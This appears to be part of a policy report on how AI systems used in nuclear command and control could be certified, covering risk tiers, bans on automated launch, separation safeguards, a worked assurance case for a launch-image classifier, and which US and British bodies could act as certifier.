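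Hays sorts uses into three levels of risk. Maintenance, equipment monitoring and training simulators are low-risk. Message routing, help with targeting and sorting information for commanders are medium-risk. High-risk uses include launching without human authorisation and threat assessments by opaque models that reduce the time humans have to decide. He ranks resilience above speed, and cites the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of what can happen when decisions are rushed. But his levels overlap. A classifier that moves suspicious images to the top of a queue both flags anomalies, which he rates low-risk, and sorts information, which he rates medium-risk.

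The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* describes an "urgent need" for frameworks, guidelines and technical standards. In April 2025, the institute brought together more than 60 officials, engineers and other specialists to work through a crisis scenario. Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026) described the institute's findings as still "emerging" in September 2026. So far, its work offers more evidence that a framework is missing than guidance on what one should contain.

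### Prohibition

A ban on fully automated launch has wide support. Hays suggests it as an international norm, and the Senate committee's draft defence act would put a version of it into US law. But Lowther and McGiffin have argued for an American dead hand, so Lin's claim that nobody has seriously proposed giving a computer the launch decision is a little too strong.

A ban on AI throughout nuclear command would be much harder to draft. Lin points out that officers almost certainly write nuclear reports with word processors that complete their phrases, which is a harmless use of AI. A better ban would name learning systems and specific functions, as Sen. Gillibrand's bill did with nuclear targeting. One advantage of such a ban over certification is that nobody has to estimate a failure rate.

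The Air Force's Global Strike Command and one of its missile wings treat the question as open. Their Air University research question, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Warfare, and Emerging Threats to Nuclear Stability*, is where else AI could be safe if it should stay out of nuclear command and control. The main argument against a broad ban is that it would also exclude AI that makes nuclear forces safer.

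### How AI could make nuclear forces safer

Lin's best examples concern the people who guard and operate the weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously evaluates them for signs of trouble such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. These evaluations produce a lot of information, and an AI tool could flag items for a person to review.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the programme covers 10,000 people, ten of whom are a real risk, and that the tool flags nine of those ten along with 1 per cent of everyone else. Reviewers would receive a manageable list of about 109 names, nine of them real risks. Supervisors might still find the tenth person if they keep up their existing checks. The harm falls on the 100 people flagged by mistake, and if a flag can end a career, others may hide a drinking problem instead of seeking help.

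Lin also suggests recognising authorised people by patterns such as the way they walk. This could keep out an intruder with a stolen pass, but it could also lock out a crew member with a sprained ankle, so a guard would need the power to override it.

A well-trained classifier in a warning centre might recognise the kind of sunlit cloud that caused the 1983 false alarm. Hays thinks AI tools could detect jamming of communications and find another route faster than people could.

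These are good reasons not to reject AI outright. But in every example the AI adds a check and the old safeguard stays in place. The argument fails if someone later removes the old safeguard to save money because the AI seems to work.

### Requirements by consequence

The table sets requirements by the worst result of a wrong output.

| Function | Failure to fear | Evidence needed | Can current methods supply it? | Default if they can't |
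|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Crews skip an inspection and a backup fails when they need it, or the model leaks weapon data | Past equipment failures, a trial beside the existing schedule, and a security check | Mostly | Keep the existing inspection schedule |
| Communications routing and cyber defence | An order arrives late, or the tool cuts off a healthy command post | Tests on a copy of the network under jamming and attack, and proof that the tool cannot alter or withhold an order | Partly: ordinary code can enforce limits, but testers can't foresee every attack | Send orders by every route, and let only people disconnect a command post |
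| Warning and decision support | A false attack, a missed attack, or a summary that omits a reason for doubt | Error rates on real events, trials with crews, and evidence that the sources fail independently | Only for narrow aids whose output people can check in time | The AI may direct people to data, but may not assess an attack or rank options |
| Critical Signal path | A weapon prearms, launches or releases without authority | A full NSCCA, including the demand that the system do "nothing else" | Only for a very small network inside a fixed limit | No learning system |

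Each system should be placed in the most demanding category that its errors can affect before a person checks them. A model that predicts part failures normally belongs in the maintenance category, but it belongs in a stricter one if engineers use it to decide whether a component on the Critical Signal path passes inspection.

Communications routing is easier to certify than it looks, because the program that carries an order can be separate from the tool that recommends a route. In *Formal Methods for NC3 Systems* (Institute for Security and Technology), Adam Wick argues that designers of future NC3 protocols should write specifications that a computer can execute, and that proof is critical for such sensitive systems. Engineers could try to prove that the carrying program never changes an order or drops a recipient, and let a learning system only suggest which route to try first. That would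 also address Hays's worry that automatic rerouting might bypass a key decision-maker.

Warning and decision support is the hardest category to certify. An analyst can open an image that a classifier has prioritized and check whether it shows a plume, but a president with six minutes to decide can't reconstruct the reasoning behind three ranked options. Present methods could support a certificate for the image classifier but not for the tool that ranks the president's options.

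### The components and the weaknesses they answer

The framework has to begin with separation, because nobody can show that a large neural network does only its job. A learning system should be unable to start, change or delay a Critical Signal. The simplest design is a one-way connection that lets data flow from the weapon system to the AI tool but not back. The Air Force already relies on separation when it lets contractors frequently update other software on a nuclear-capable aircraft.

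Warning centres also need independent sensors, and at least one channel from a sensor to the crew that contains no learning system. Otherwise, two sensors whose software learned from the same recordings may make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. Crews have to practise regularly with the non-AI channel to be able to use it in a crisis. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study of non-nuclear command written for the British Foreign Office, similarly concludes that staff must keep the skills to challenge machine outputs and to work when systems degrade.

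Freezing each version stops a supplier from changing a model after the tests. The government would have to hold the weights to compare them with the certified copy. Freezing doesn't help if someone sabotaged the model before delivery, so developers also need to control the training data and keep custody records for it.

An independent verifier should repeat the training where possible and assume that someone has tried to sabotage it. The verifier should also limit how many versions a developer may submit and replace the hidden test data regularly, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely and each failure reveals something about the data.

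Even a sound tool can make its users worse at their jobs, so testers need to measure the crew and the machine together. A trial should include night shifts, short deadlines and planted errors. A certificate for an AI agent would also have to cover only a named role, stated conditions and a fixed set of tools.

Every certificate should expire, because the world around a system can change without anyone declaring a change to the system itself. An expiry date also means that an overworked office has to find new evidence for an old system or switch it off, rather than leave it running by default.

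Rare failures may appear only after years of service, so crews need to report errors and near misses. These reports need to go directly to the certifier, because a program office that received them first would have a reason to play them down. Crews are more likely to report if what they say can't be used to punish them.

Finally, the certifier needs the authority to withdraw a certificate even if the commander who uses the system objects. That authority is only useful if crews can work without the system the same day, because a certifier is unlikely to withdraw a certificate if doing so would leave a warning centre unable to detect an attack.

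### An assurance case for a launch classifier

Suppose the Space Force wants to use the launch classifier to decide which satellite images analysts look at first. The classifier doesn't send alerts, and the older alarm, which uses hand-written rules, keeps running on a separate computer. The numbers in this example are invented.

The top claim is that, for the next 12 months, crews using the classifier in this warning centre will be no more likely to miss a launch or report a false one than they are today. The benchmark is the present procedure because that procedure would also fail a requirement of perfection.

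| Narrower claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses fewer than one in 100 launches of the missile and rocket types on a stated list | 600 recorded launches that the developers have never seen, with at most one miss | A missile type that isn't on the list |
| The version in service is the one that verifiers tested, and nobody sabotaged its training | A bit-for-bit comparison, custody records and a second training run by the verifiers | An insider who altered a recording before it reached the protected store |
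| The classifier changes only the order of the images, and its label never counts as evidence of a launch | Inspection of the surrounding code, a test with the classifier switched off, and a review of the reporting rules | A later upgrade that connects it to the alert line |
| Crews miss no more launches with the classifier than without it | Shifts with and without it, by day and night, with planted errors | Habits that form after the trial |

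The limit of one miss comes from the same statistics as the zero-failure bound. If the true miss rate were one in 100, the classifier would have about a 2 per cent chance of missing at most one of the 600 launches. Its chance of missing at most two would be about 6 per cent, which is too high for 95 per cent confidence. The launches also need to come from different places, seasons and satellites, or they will provide less evidence.

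If the classifier can only reorder images, it can do harm either by making a harmless image look like a launch or by drawing attention away from a real one.

At its permitted error rate, the classifier would put a false label on about 100 images a day. One analyst could check them in less than two hours, at a minute each, but the danger is that she would wrongly accept one. If analysts accepted one false label in 100, the centre would report about one false launch a day. To keep false reports below one a year, they would have to accept fewer than one in 36,500, and no realistic trial could show that they met that standard.

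The protection therefore has to come from procedure. Crews could report a launch only on grounds the existing rules allow, such as confirmation by a second sensor. The classifier's label would only prompt an analyst to examine an image.

For missed launches, let $m$ be the share of launches that the classifier wrongly puts low in the queue. Suppose crews miss 1 per cent of the launches near the top. The older alarm draws their attention to most of the others, and they miss 5 per cent of those. Overall, the chance of missing a launch is

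$$0.01(1-m) + 0.05m.$$

If $m$ is 0.01, crews miss about one launch in 100. If they miss two in 100 without the classifier, it halves their misses.

The list of missile types is the weakest point. Suppose a rival starts firing a new type of missile with an unfamiliar plume, and the classifier puts half of those launches low in the queue. Crews then miss 3 per cent of the new missile's launches, compared with 2 per cent without the classifier. If the centre switched off the older alarm and crews found only half of the low-ranked launches, they would miss about 26 per cent. The certificate should therefore be valid only while the older alarm is running.

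The certificate also wouldn't cover a mass attack, since there are no recordings of one. That matters less here than it would for an automatic alert, because if hundreds of missiles were rising, analysts would probably see launches no matter where in the queue they started looking.

A certifier should revoke approval if the classifier misses two successive launches of the same type that other sensors detect. If the classifier missed 1 in 100 launches at random, it would miss both launches in a given pair only about once in 10,000 times. Two misses in a row would be much more likely to mean that it didn't recognise the type.

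On this evidence, a certifier could reasonably approve the classifier for a year. The case doesn't require anyone to understand all the classifier's weights because it depends mostly on the older alarm, the second sensor and the limits on what the classifier may do.

### Objections

Officers worry that rivals will adopt AI without waiting to certify it. Maj. Gen. Neuman told the 2025 panel that the United States will lose if it doesn't think about AI, as Zimo's *Američka vojska istražuje veliku integraciju umjetne inteligencije u svoj nuklearni arsenal* reported. Adm. Correll warned in August 2026 that AI may help adversaries act in ways that leave less time for decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

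Requirements that depend on consequences answer much of this worry, because maintenance tools could go ahead quickly while the long checks fell on a few functions. For those functions, being first is worth little. If Russia fields a faster warning classifier, American crews gain no safety by trusting an untested one. Forces that can survive an attack do more to protect them, because then nobody has to decide within minutes. Lin makes a related point: a country without vulnerable silo missiles would have less reason to launch on warning. (He takes no position on whether to give them up.)

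The objection is strongest for cyber defence, where an attacker's AI might act within seconds. A certifier could approve in advance a tool that isolates minor computers by itself, while people still decide whether to disconnect a command post.

Secrecy is harder to solve, because outsiders can't check a test whose data and results are classified. Hays names proprietary systems and excessive compartmentalization as barriers to accountability. But reviewers can work in secret and still be independent of the developers, as an NSCCA team does. A government could also publish its method, as the Air Force has done with its nuclear software manual, and tell Congress how many certificates it granted, refused and withdrew. Legislators would then have reason to question a certifier that never refused anything, though the public would still have to take the test results on trust.

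A certificate could also create false confidence, one of Shanahan's main worries about AI. Officers may remember that a tool is certified and forget that the certificate covers only single launches of listed types. Showing those limits on the screen would help. Testers could also measure false confidence by telling the crew in half of the trials that the tool is certified. If those crews catch fewer planted errors than the others, the certificate is doing harm, and the certifier should change the training or refuse approval.

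Refusing AI can also do harm if it keeps older, riskier systems in service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* describes an NC3 system that is decades old and badly needs an upgrade. However, engineers can do most of that upgrade without a learning system, by replacing old radios, computers and hand-written programs with new ones that existing rules cover. Hays also notes that moving from analogue to digital equipment brings new cyber vulnerabilities, so older systems aren't always riskier.

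Where a learning system outperforms the old one, the objection is sound. A certifier should have to compare the two and record the downsides of refusing the learning system. In the classifier example, refusing would mean accepting two missed launches in 100 instead of one, though that might still be the right decision.

### Who could run it in the United States

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that five organisations write the framework, including STRATCOM, the NNSA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has experience of attacking AI systems to find their flaws. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would then apply it. The CDAO already handles AI testing, and STRATCOM knows how crews would use the tools. But STRATCOM wants these tools for itself, and part of the CDAO's job is to spread AI through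 the department, so neither is independent enough of a system's users and promoters to be a credible certifier.

The Air Force Safety Center already oversees checks this strict for nuclear software, but it would need a new mandate to cover warning and decision support. The NNSA's laboratories have scientists with security clearances and experience testing frontier models, but they don't certify the Pentagon's systems.

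The US government also has a taskforce on testing AI for national security, with experts from the departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce could share methods and staff, but it exists for research and testing, not to decide which AI a warning centre may use.

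These bodies could divide the work. The Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates the Pentagon and the Energy Department on the nuclear arsenal, could set the rules. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends adding DARPA and the CDAO to the council or one of its subcommittees, and notes that the law doesn't specify the subcommittees, so the council could itself create one for AI. The laboratories could run the tests. A safety office outside STRATCOM would grant and withdraw certificates, but it would need a Pentagon directive or an act of Congress for authority over warning and decision support.

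Staff would be the next shortage. If 25 of the Air Force's 100 or more NC3 systems each added one learning component, and each check occupied ten specialists for a year (the 25 and the ten are invented), the certifier would need 250 people with security clearances who understood neural networks. STRATCOM is already short of such people. In the 2025 testimony that Hays quotes, Cotton told the Senate that his command required data scientists with AI expertise who could work at several levels of classification.

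The certifier would also need a realistic copy of a warning centre, a protected library of launch recordings, and serving crews for trials. The White House has called for a test range for national security AI, but it depends on funding from Congress. Crews may be harder to get than funding, because they cannot staff the real warning centre while they are taking part in a trial.

### Who could run it in Britain

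Britain's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator is a more natural candidate, because British defence projects already have to argue in a safety case that a system is safe for its purpose. A launch classifier would fit that practice fairly easily. But the regulator belongs to the Ministry of Defence, which also runs the nuclear force. The civilian Office for Nuclear Regulation is more independent and helped write the three-country principles on AI in nuclear power, but in the weapons programme it licenses sites and does not assess warning software or advice to a prime minister.

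Neither regulator has a clear public mandate over AI in nuclear warning or decision support, and it is uncertain whether either has the staff or facilities to test it. The government would have to assign that authority and pay for a test centre with access to real crews.

Britain would also depend on American cooperation. It buys its Trident missiles from the United States and receives warning data from American satellites. If the United States added a learning system to that warning network, a British regulator might see only its output. To certify the system for British use, the regulator would need the American test results, and probably the weights and training data. Without them, the regulator could still require British crews to confirm any warning through the radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, provided the software there had not been trained on the same data.
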